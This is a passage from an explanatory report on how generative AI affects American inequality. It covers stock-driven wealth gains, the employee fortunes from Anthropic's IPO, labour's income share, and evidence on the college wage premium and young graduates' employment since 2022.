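| Bottom half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The richest 1 per cent received about half of the $31 trillion gain, and the richest tenth received nearly nine tenths. Moving the 37 per cent up or down by a point hardly changes this. Each group gained roughly in proportion to the shares it owned at the start, so the boom has mostly enlarged an existing gap. The rich end up with a larger part of total wealth because they keep more of their money in shares than other people do. Shares and mutual funds make up more than half of the top 0.1 per cent's assets, while most middle-class families have their wealth in a home.

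The table understates what ordinary families gained, because the Fed counts workplace retirement accounts separately. It may also understate the gains at the very top. Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes every group owns the same mix of shares, so its data cannot show whether the richest households own more AI stocks than other rich households.

Nobody knows what shares would be worth without AI, but the figures limit how much it can have added to the top wealth share. If AI accounts for half of the $31 trillion gain, the richest 1 per cent would have 30.8 per cent of household wealth without that half, instead of 32.5, a difference of 1.7 points. The difference would be 0.8 points if AI accounts for a quarter of the gain, and 3.8 points if it accounts for all of it. Including retirement accounts would lower these estimates somewhat.

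The highest figure is unrealistic because it counts from the end of 2022, just after a slump. The next 9 per cent's shareholdings had been worth $15.7 trillion a year earlier, so more than a quarter of their later gain only recovered what they had lost. AI has probably added one or two percentage points to a wealth share that has risen by almost ten since 1989. That is a fast increase for under four years, but most of the concentration came earlier. In 2024, nine of the ten richest Americans on the Forbes list owed their fortunes to information technology. Krugman attributes most such fortunes to network effects, which make a product like Microsoft Office hard to avoid because everyone else uses it.

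### Anthropic's listing

An AI company can also create large fortunes before the public can buy its shares. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Employees held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and other equity pay covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At the closing price, these holdings were worth over $270 billion.

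Most of the gain came before the first day of trading. An option to buy a share at $2.91 was already worth $80.09 at the offer price. Investors who bought at the offer price were up 17 per cent by the close, or about $14 billion in total, while those who bought at the opening price were down 13 per cent.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each held about 240 million shares. Reports valued each stake at $14 billion in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*) and about $20 billion at the listing (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*). Compton (2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*) puts the combined stake of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or an average of about $44 million each. People who joined early received far more than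 that. Fore (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*) reports that at least 400 early employees would have $100 million or more, and an estimate that Cameron cites puts the number at 600.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, lists Amazon and Google among the outside investors that also did well, and reports that the investment firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion stake. Part of Amazon's and Google's gain passes to their shareholders, including many people with ordinary pension funds. So some of the public owned a little of Anthropic before the listing, but only through companies whose value depends mostly on other things.

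The employees are hard to fit into the ownership account, because they got their assets by working. Many were highly paid for scarce skills, but their fortunes came from being paid partly in equity. An engineer with the same degree and abilities at a company that pays only in cash would have received nothing from the listing.

Even a record listing has little effect on the national figures. The employees' $270 billion is about 0.15 per cent of American household wealth, and it came too late to appear in the Fed's mid-2026 data. New AI fortunes affect the ranking of the very richest people more than the share of wealth held by the top 1 per cent, which contains about 1.4 million households.

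### Paper gains

A gain on shares stays on paper until the owner sells, when it becomes realised income that the owner can spend and the government usually taxes. Realised gains also go mainly to the top, and Megaw reports that the top 1 per cent in Oregon take 58 per cent of them. But most of the wealth that AI has added is still on paper. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing and stood about 45 per cent above that price on 4 December. For a co-founder with 240 million shares, that difference is about $9 billion. The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so they may never spend much of this money on themselves.

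Whole groups can also lose their gains. The richest 1 per cent lost $2.3 trillion on shares in the last quarter of 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Top 1% of U.S. Households Took a $2 Trillion Hit Last Quarter*. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the next 9 per cent lost 43 per cent of the value of their shares in three years and took another three to recover. In the Fed's 2020 figures, the top 1 per cent's share of wealth fell from 28.5 per cent in 2000 to 25.3 per cent in 2002. A comparable fall now would erase everything AI can plausibly have added to the top 1 per cent's share. Zwick thinks the recent split among the rich looks like the result of "very specific economic shocks" rather than a deep structural change.

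The top share of wealth recovered after the crashes of 2000 and 2008 and later passed its old peaks, which suggests that market downturns may not reduce inequality for long. People who can afford to wait keep their shares through a crash, while people who lose their jobs in the recession that follows may have to sell.

AI could also increase inequality more slowly through its effects on wages and profits, which a crash in share prices would not undo. Share prices are a poor measure of these effects because investors can be wrong about which companies will earn the profits, or whether the profits will arrive at all. National income statistics record what companies and workers actually received.

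### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of American income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Generative AI cannot have caused that fall, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, though older forms of automation may have contributed. In eleven other rich countries, by contrast, labour's share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021.

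Economists have blamed capital's rising share of income on new technology, foreign competition, the growth of dominant firms, weaker unions and an ageing population. Which cause is right matters for the ownership account, because each benefits different people. The usual figures count all of capital's income, including the part that only replaces worn-out machines and outdated software. In 2015 the economist Matthew Rognlie subtracted this depreciation and found that the long rise in capital's share in the large rich economies came almost entirely from housing. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves, so expensive housing raises the capital share even when no company earns more. On his figures, many of the winners were middle-class homeowners. But his data stop before the technology boom of the past decade, so they offer little evidence on whether company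 profits have driven the more recent change.

Wages can also rise while labour's share falls. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If the share drops from 60 to 57 per cent while output per hour rises from $100 to $110, hourly pay rises from $60 to $62.70. Autor and Kausik argue that wages have usually risen when the share has fallen. They estimate that the falling share contributed about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that a further 1 per cent fall would raise wages by 2.4 per cent.

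The general point is sound, but the estimate is fragile. Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which is positive if capital is in dollars and negative if it is in thousands of dollars. Switching units turns the predicted wage gain into a loss if the rest of the formula is unchanged. The result also assumes competitive markets. They accept that wages will fall if companies are using market power to take a larger share, and add that inequality rises in either case.

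Krugman argued in October 2026 that spending on data centres will speed the fall in labour's share of income. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), he explains how this spending crowds out other investment. When the economy is near full employment, companies seeking to borrow more must compete for a limited supply of savings, so interest rates rise and other borrowers cancel their projects. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), he works out what this means for employment. A typical large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The US economy has an average of about $700,000 in fixed assets per worker, so the same money spread over the rest of the economy would support more than 10,000 jobs. He does not expect mass unemployment, but thinks real wages could conceivably fall.

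The comparison is too strong because it assumes that every dollar for data centres comes out of other investment. Some of the money may come from abroad, or from cash that technology companies would otherwise have returned to shareholders. The $700,000 figure is also an average across assets that employ very different numbers of people. Krugman names housing construction as one of the sectors hit hardest, but a finished house employs almost nobody, so moving money from houses to data centres eliminates far fewer permanent jobs than moving it from factories or warehouses. The effect on labour's share therefore depends on which projects companies and builders cancel, and his figure of 1 per cent as many jobs is closer to an upper limit on the damage than to an estimate of it.

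## How could AI raise or lower the reward to a degree?

The education account depends on how AI changes graduates' pay relative to everyone else's. In the race between education and technology, AI could raise or lower employers' demand for graduates, and it could also let more people do graduate work.

Earlier software automated little graduate work because programmers had to spell out every step. They could do that for bookkeeping, but nobody can write complete rules for making a persuasive argument. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that modern AI learns from examples instead. It can therefore attempt tasks that people do well without being able to say how.

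### Substitution: AI does the graduate's task

Suppose a market research analyst earns $40 an hour and takes ten hours to write a report, so the report costs $400. If AI drafts it for $5 and the analyst spends an hour checking it, the cost falls to $45. An analyst who still writes reports without AI must match that price, and so earns $4.50 an hour.

Analysts who use AI can keep their old hourly pay, but there may not be enough work for all of them. Each report now takes a tenth of the time, so to keep every analyst busy, clients would have to order ten times as many reports and spend $450 for every $400 they spent before. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, think that if programming became cheaper, demand for it could plausibly grow a lot, but they are less sure about advertising. Analysts who lose their jobs will apply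 for other graduate jobs, which can also hold down pay in occupations where AI does little of the work.

New technology has replaced skilled workers before. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* contrasts nineteenth-century power looms, which let less skilled machine operators replace weavers, with electricity and computers, which mostly increased demand for educated workers. Bernanke's view that technology favours the skilled fits electricity and computers much better than it fits power looms.

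### Complementarity: AI frees the graduate for better work

Suppose a lawyer spends 20 hours a week searching case law, which is worth $60 an hour to clients, and 20 hours advising them, which is worth $300 an hour. The week's work is worth $7,200. If AI does the searching at almost no cost and the lawyer advises clients for all 40 hours, the week's work is worth $12,000.

But other lawyers can buy the same tool, and they will also have more hours to sell. If the extra competition pushes the price of advice below $180 an hour, the lawyer earns less than before. Complementarity therefore raises pay only if there is enough demand for the remaining tasks.

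The economist Glenn Loury (2026) expects AI to complement high-level thinking at first, increasing inequality before its benefits spread. He sees judgement as the scarce skill. AI can produce a polished financial report in seconds, but an experienced analyst is more likely than a junior one to notice when the report's assumptions make no sense.

A degree does not guarantee that kind of judgement. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. The gains depended on how well people could get useful answers from the model and check them, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. If that holds at work, complementarity may widen pay gaps among graduates more than it raises the premium for having a degree.

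### Compression: AI helps weaker workers most

The best-known evidence that AI narrows the gap between more and less skilled workers comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents at a large business software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. Access raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced agents. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

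The likely reason is that the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on. Agents also kept some of their gains when the system broke down, so they had apparently learned something themselves.

Noy and Zhang ran their experiment online in early 2023 with 453 professionals, including marketers, managers and grant writers. Each completed two short writing tasks, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent. People who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second if they worked without ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades, compared with 0.14 for those who could use it.

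Most of the ChatGPT group barely edited ChatGPT's text, and their work earned no higher grades than its unedited output. Their work probably became more equal because the same system wrote most of it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such experiments, calls this "passive pasting" and warns that employers may automate tasks that people complete this way. Compression may then be a short stage before substitution. Autor and Thompson compare it to chess, where teams of humans and computers briefly beat computers alone, until the computers improved.

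Both experiments are early results from systems much weaker than today's, and neither shows what happens to pay. Suppose a company pays support agents $8 for each issue they resolve. A novice who resolves two an hour earns $16 an hour, and an experienced agent who resolves three earns $24. AI raises the novice's output by 30 per cent and leaves the experienced agent's unchanged, so the novice now earns $20.80. But more people can now do the job well, so the company may be able to cut its rate. If it pays $7.20 an issue, the novice earns $18.72 and the experienced agent earns $21.60, a tenth less than before.

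### Later tests

A larger trial at the Chinese company Alibaba partly confirmed the customer-support result. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 fairly new agents, about half of whom were randomly assigned an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Access cut the time taken to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 per cent but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1 per cent, partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem. Weaker agents improved most, while the top fifth got worse ratings and more repeat contacts, possibly because using the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

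Studies disagree about whether AI helps junior or experienced programmers more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites trials with 4,867 developers in which AI raised output by 26 per cent, mainly among junior staff, and another in which it slowed experienced developers by 19 per cent on their own projects. The slowdown involved tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But in a study of more than 160,000 developers, the gains went mainly to experienced people. In Kenya, AI business advice helped stronger entrepreneurs and hurt weaker ones. *AI and jobs* suggests a plausible reason for the mixed results: less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

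Most of these studies compare people within one occupation, who often have similar schooling. Everyone in Noy and Zhang's experiment had been to college, so it cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between graduates and non-graduates. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test in Argentina, in which more and less educated adults had to answer a boss's email using an attached report. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores) and the more educated group's by 0.834. This cut the gap between them by about three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139. Less educated people with AI did better than more educated people without it.

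The result is good evidence about short office tasks. When participants then answered questions without AI, those who had used it earlier did no worse than those who had not, but a gap of 0.200 remained between the education groups. These groups do not match the American categories exactly, since 29 per cent of the more educated group had not finished their courses. The experiment also took place outside any company, so it could not show whether an employer would have hired the less educated participants.

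### Autor and Thompson's expertise argument

Autor and Thompson think the effect on pay depends on which of a job's tasks AI takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), they compare two groups of American clerks whose routine work computers had partly automated:

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
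| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that needed more training. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more, after adjusting for inflation. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could then do that job, so employment rose and inflation-adjusted pay fell.

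In the model, a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines cannot. A job's level is the difficulty of its hardest task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a worker has expertise e and machines can do all specialised tasks up to level I, the worker can do any job with a level up to the larger of e and I. Suppose a job has level 0.6 and a worker has expertise 0.4. When I is 0.5, machines already do most of the job's specialised tasks, which makes the people in it more productive, but the worker still cannot enter. When I reaches 0.6, anyone can do the remaining tasks, and pay falls to the level of other jobs that need no special expertise. Steady progress in AI can therefore raise pay in an occupation for years and then lower it sharply.

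Evidence from 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 fits the argument fairly well. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. Autor and Thompson measure expertise by how rare and specialised the words in a job's task descriptions are, which is ingenious but indirect. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because software made each clerk so productive that companies needed fewer of them. Telephone operators don't fit the pattern at all, because automation removed nearly all of their work.

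AI takes over routine coding, which is a minor task for senior software engineers but the main skill junior ones sell. Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers' pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall, though more people may enter the field. Since companies still need experienced engineers, newcomers will have to learn some other way, perhaps through apprenticeships or longer formal courses. Longer courses would make credentials more important and favour people who can afford to study for longer.

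Autor hopes that AI will let people without elite degrees do some of the work now reserved for experts. He and Thompson mention health care, law, design, contracting and the skilled trades. In their main example, AI helps nurse practitioners make diagnoses that only doctors now make, so patients get cheaper care, nurse practitioners earn more and doctors may earn less. But American nurse practitioners normally have at least a master's degree, so the example shows how AI could narrow pay gaps among graduates and offers little to a care worker without a degree. Autor's hope is more relevant to the gap between graduates and non-graduates in contracting and the trades, where a builder could use AI for design work or paperwork that once needed a graduate.

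### When a credential outlasts the skill

Licences can decide who benefits from the same technology, and Autor and Thompson expect "medical guilds" to resist giving nurse practitioners more freedom. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a will that takes four hours to write, and AI cuts the time to one hour. A paralegal using AI could write it in five hours and would do so for $400. If the law allows that, the price falls and the paralegal gains. If only a lawyer may draft a will for a client, which is broadly the rule in most American states, the lawyer may be able to keep charging $1,000 for an hour's work. The result then looks like complementarity, even though AI would have caused compression without the licence.

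A licence protects lawyers' prices better than it protects their jobs. If AI lets each lawyer write four times as many wills, three quarters of the hours spent on wills will disappear unless demand grows, and lawyers who need work will start to undercut each other. Clients may also use AI to write their own wills, since the rules cover only paid legal services. And legislators can change the rules, especially if voters want cheaper services.

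Liability protects credentials in a similar way. Inference Magazine argues that AI systems will not become legal persons, so a human will have to be responsible for what they do. A company may want a qualified engineer to sign off a bridge design even if AI did all the calculations, because the engineer can be sued or lose a licence. But if one engineer can responsibly check the work that ten used to do, fewer engineers will be needed to sign off designs. The protection would also weaken if insurers or AI companies agreed to cover the losses.

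Employers also use degrees to screen applicants. A degree may show that someone is intelligent and reliable even if the job uses nothing they studied. Inference Magazine reports an estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan that this signalling accounts for two thirds of the college wage premium. If he is right, graduates would still earn nearly 50% more than people with only a high school diploma even if AI made everything graduates had learned worthless, as long as the signal stayed as strong. His estimate is high, and the signal may weaken. If students can get good grades by handing in AI's work, employers will learn less about them from a degree. But AI also makes weak applicants' cover letters and written tests look better, which could make employers rely on degrees even more.

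*Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) cites a study of millions of job advertisements, which found that employers were asking for specific skills more often and degrees less often. This is weak evidence that the protection is failing, since an employer can drop a degree requirement and still hire graduates. The case for all three kinds of protection rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because the experiments on support agents, writers and programmers did not involve licensed work.

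### Manning's objection

Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues in *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* (2024) that the compression results can mislead, because pay gaps can narrow within occupations while widening between them. Suppose a warehouse packer earns $20 an hour, a weak analyst $40 and a strong analyst $60. AI leaves the packer's pay unchanged but raises the weak analyst's to $60 and the strong analyst's to $66. The gap between the analysts shrinks from $20 to $6, but their average pay rises from 2.5 times the packer's to more than three times. If analysts have degrees and packers do not, the college wage premium has gone up.

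Manning reports that the jobs in which AI could most increase productivity are mostly well paid, with a peak at around $90,000 a year. He acknowledges that these figures are predictions, made by comparing descriptions of jobs with what AI can do. They also measure exposure, which, like heavy use of AI, does not show whether workers gain or lose. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), for example, exposure is associated with lower pay for highly educated workers.

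He also doubts that the novices who gain most from AI today will keep their jobs as it improves. Suppose a support centre has 50 novices, who each resolve two issues an hour for $16, and 50 experienced agents, who each resolve three for $24. Together they resolve 250 issues an hour, at a wage cost of $8 per issue for both groups. If AI raises each novice's output to 2.6 issues an hour, the centre can resolve 280. With only 250 to resolve, it can cut staff. At current wages, an issue handled by a novice now costs about $6.15, so the company would save most by letting about ten experienced agents go.

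Manning fears the opposite. His prediction becomes more likely once AI can resolve the simple issues without human help. The company then needs people only for the difficult ones, so it will keep the experienced agents and dismiss novices. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write that companies might hire more novices or develop AI that replaces the agents altogether. They add that their data do not show wages, total demand for workers or who was hired.

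## What has happened to graduates' pay and jobs since 2022?

The college wage premium in the United States has fallen from 87 to 78 per cent since 2022, or by 0.051 in log terms, according to a study by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution. The study compares graduates with everyone who has no degree, including people who started college and left, whereas most studies of the premium compare graduates only with high school leavers.

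In the four years since 2022, the graduate pay premium has fallen by about a quarter of the amount it rose between 1979 and 2022. The premium was 51 per cent in 1979 and is now back at its mid-1990s level, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026).

### Did demand for graduates fall?

Azar and his co-authors infer what happened to demand by running the race formula backwards:

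change in relative demand = σ × change in premium + change in relative supply

Research finds that demand for graduates fell relative to demand for non-graduates every year from 2022 to 2026. This is the first sustained fall in data going back to 1914.

The size of the fall in demand depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If the relative supply of graduates kept growing at 1.96 per cent a year, as it did between 1999 and 2017, it grew by 7.8 per cent over four years. With a σ of 1.62, Autor, Goldin and Katz's estimate, the first term is 1.62 × −5.1, or −8.3 per cent, so demand would have fallen by only about half a per cent in total. With a σ of 4, the average that Havranek and colleagues found, it would have fallen by more than 12 per cent.

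If demand for graduates had merely stopped growing, the ordinary increase in their supply would have lowered the wage premium by 7.8 ÷ 1.62, or about 4.8 log points, which is nearly all of the actual drop. For decades, demand had grown fast enough to absorb each year's new graduates, but after 2022 it no longer did.

The college wage premium began to stagnate long before ChatGPT. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports that it was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2000. The

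 comparison comes from *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025), by Leila Bengali, Robert Valletta and Cindy Zhao. They find that from about 2000 employers became more willing to hire non-graduates when graduates grew expensive. The ratio of online job advertisements requiring a degree to those that did not fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 in 2020. Bengali told McKay that she would not attribute the pattern specifically to AI.

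One possible reason is that employers had fewer new technologies to master. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* presents a model in which skilled workers are better at learning a technology while it is new, and other people catch up once it becomes standard. Invention sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s, so skilled workers' advantage stopped growing. If the model is right, AI should raise the premium at first because it is a new technology.

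These older trends explain well why the premium was no longer rising, but not as well why it was roughly flat for two decades and then fell by 0.051 in four years.

### AI's part of the fall

Azar and his co-authors estimate AI's contribution by comparing occupations. They use an index that scores each occupation from 0 to 1 by how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. In 2022 the average graduate worked in an occupation that scored 0.473, and the average non-graduate in one that scored 0.302. By 2026, wages in a fully exposed occupation had fallen by 0.086 in log terms relative to wages in an occupation with no exposure. Multiplying the two gives AI's contribution to the premium:

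(0.473 − 0.302) × 0.086 = 0.0147

That is about 29 per cent of the total fall of 0.051. The College Investor reports the economists' range as 28 to 32 per cent. Without that part of the fall, graduates would now earn about 80 per cent more than other workers, rather than 78 per cent.

The economists describe the pattern as noncausal. Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, does not think AI is driving it, but his post gives no reason. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, so anything else that hurt office workers after 2022, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, would look like an effect of AI. But the method understates the damage if displaced workers push down pay in less exposed jobs.

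Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) study how much each year of schooling adds to pay in *Practice Makes Perfect*. They warn that a fall in this premium after 2022 proves little by itself, because the premium had already stopped rising. They therefore compare occupations exposed to AI with others and test whether the same difference appears before 2022. *AI and the Graduate Premium* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in highly exposed occupations a year of schooling now adds about half a percentage point less to pay than it did, a loss of roughly 7 per cent of its former value. For a four-year degree, the loss is about 2 per cent of pay. This is close to the loss predicted from the exposure index, which makes it a little more likely that AI accounts for some of the fall.

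### Lower pay, or fewer jobs?

Researchers disagree about whether employers have cut pay or hiring for workers exposed to AI. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find lower pay but no detectable change in employment. They compare occupations more exposed than 90 per cent of others with occupations less exposed than 90 per cent. Wages in the more exposed occupations fell by 4.9 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, pay in job advertisements by 8.7 per cent, and starting pay by 10.8 per cent.

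*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds almost the opposite, using records from the payroll company ADP. In these records, young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen far behind, but their base pay has hardly diverged, and starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious relationship with exposure. Payroll records should be a more reliable source on starting pay than the advertisements and online profiles that Azar and colleagues use. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs, so employers may have cut pay in ways the study doesn't measure.

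Experience also seems to affect who loses. *Practice Makes Perfect* found that in exposed occupations, the first 18 or so years of experience became more valuable and later years less so, according to SmarterArticles. The Dallas Express reports a similar result from the Dallas Fed. Exposure is associated with modest wage gains where experienced workers earn much more than beginners, and with weaker wage growth where they earn about the same. The customer-support experiments, in which AI helped novices catch up, suggested that experience would matter less, but novices have to be hired before the tool can help them.

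*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) suggests that the lowest-paid workers exposed to AI have lost most. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They measure exposure by how people actually use Anthropic's Claude instead of by what AI could do. They report that real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3 per cent for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change.

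Edlich and Slok's "decline in real wage growth" must mean that wages are 6.7 per cent lower than they would have been, because they put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The phrase alone could also mean that a raise of 1 per cent became one of 0.93 per cent. If wages are 6.7 per cent lower, the figure for service workers is hard to believe. Few service jobs involve much chatbot use, so the estimate probably depends on a small number of occupations.

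AI could plausibly widen the gap between graduates and non-graduates, but a large effect is less plausible. In the payroll data, in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, outcomes differ with exposure to AI for workers up to the age of 30, not just for the very young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think experience may protect non-graduates less than it protects graduates. A receptionist or an office clerk may therefore be worse placed than a lawyer whose job is equally exposed. Such losses would widen the gap, but most non-graduates work in jobs with little exposure to AI, so the effect on the non-graduate average is small.

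Exposure scores are also only a rough guide to who uses AI. Edlich and Slok describe a national survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which these scores explained only about half of the variation in use between workers. Differences between individuals explained much of the rest. The large gap in AI use that the Federal Reserve found between education levels is an average, and use varies a lot between people with similar jobs. Bick's survey also found that chat records overstate generic uses such as editing and programming, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures exposure from Claude's logs.

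### Five studies of young workers

The average pay of all graduates changes slowly, so economists have looked for AI's effects among people just starting work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, links degree records to jobs and earnings. An earlier bureau paper, by Lee Tucker, uses employers' records. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) describes both. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the years since ChatGPT with earlier recessions.

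| Study | Data | Who is compared with whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls of 3.5 to 5 million employees, to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 in the most exposed two fifths of occupations, with the same ages in the other three fifths | Employment 19% below where it would be had it kept pace |
| Tucker | Employers' records, for ten quarters after ChatGPT | Ages 22–24 in the most exposed fifth of industries, with less exposed industries | Employment down 12%; hiring elsewhere steady |
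| *Graduating into Disruption* | Degree records linked to jobs and earnings | New graduates in the most exposed tenth of majors, with less exposed majors | Employment down 5 points, initial earnings down 13% |
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey, to August 2026 | Graduates aged 22–25, with older graduates and with young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026 |
| Meng and Chen | Employment by industry, to the end of 2025 | Ages 22–24 with ages 35–44, in exposed and other industries | Relative employment of the young down about 16% |

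The 19 per cent fall in the payroll study is relative to less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Total employment in that age group fell by only 2 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and workers over 35 in the exposed occupations did about as well as those in other occupations.

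The Census paper follows graduates into whatever work they find. Hill (2026) explains in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the study scored each field by the jobs its graduates had usually entered and how many tasks in those jobs AI could do. The study lists 142 majors. For the most exposed tenth, about half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired graduates, and the rest came from graduates moving to different industries, especially restaurants and shops. The earnings gap narrowed as these graduates changed jobs, but it had not closed by the end of the data.

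These results and Fairlie and Wu's can all be true, though they seem to conflict. A computer science graduate who works in a restaurant is employed, so she doesn't add to the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu also count all recent graduates. If a tenth of them studied the most exposed majors, a 5-point fall in that group's employment rate would lower the overall rate by half a point, which could easily go undetected in a household survey. Finally, Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four previous summers, so any damage that AI had done by 2023 is partly in their baseline.

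Their study is better evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, which Larry Fink and others had feared. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently, the unemployment rate was nearly two points higher but still showed no significant increase in the summer of 2026.

Official figures for recent graduates look poor but not disastrous. Gioino reports that 5.6 per cent were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, above the national rate, and that 42 per cent had jobs that do not normally require a degree. The share in such jobs has risen slightly over three years but is still lower than after the 2008 recession, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Young workers exposed to AI are too small a group to move national unemployment much. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Dallas Fed, calculated that if every job lost by this group had left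 someone unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

### How much of this is AI?

Hill points out that earnings for the graduates most exposed to AI had begun to weaken before ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also places the decline before the release. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects remote work, because young people are harder to train when nobody is in the office. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do from home. The Daily Upside reports that the Fed's researchers still found a gap between younger and older workers when they compared those in equally exposed jobs.

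In the payroll study, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply during the pandemic, relative to the least exposed, and then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and the decline continued even after interest rates had stopped rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the decline when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. Adjusting for remote work narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 18 points to 15.

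The most persuasive result is that young people's employment fell in occupations where workers mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Remote work or high interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

Adjusting for education makes a much larger difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves a gap of 8 points, which is not reliably distinguishable from zero. One possible explanation is that AI is best at the knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Another is that something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt the job market for educated young workers. National surveys also show a smaller decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap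 was 2 points in the Census Bureau's main annual survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

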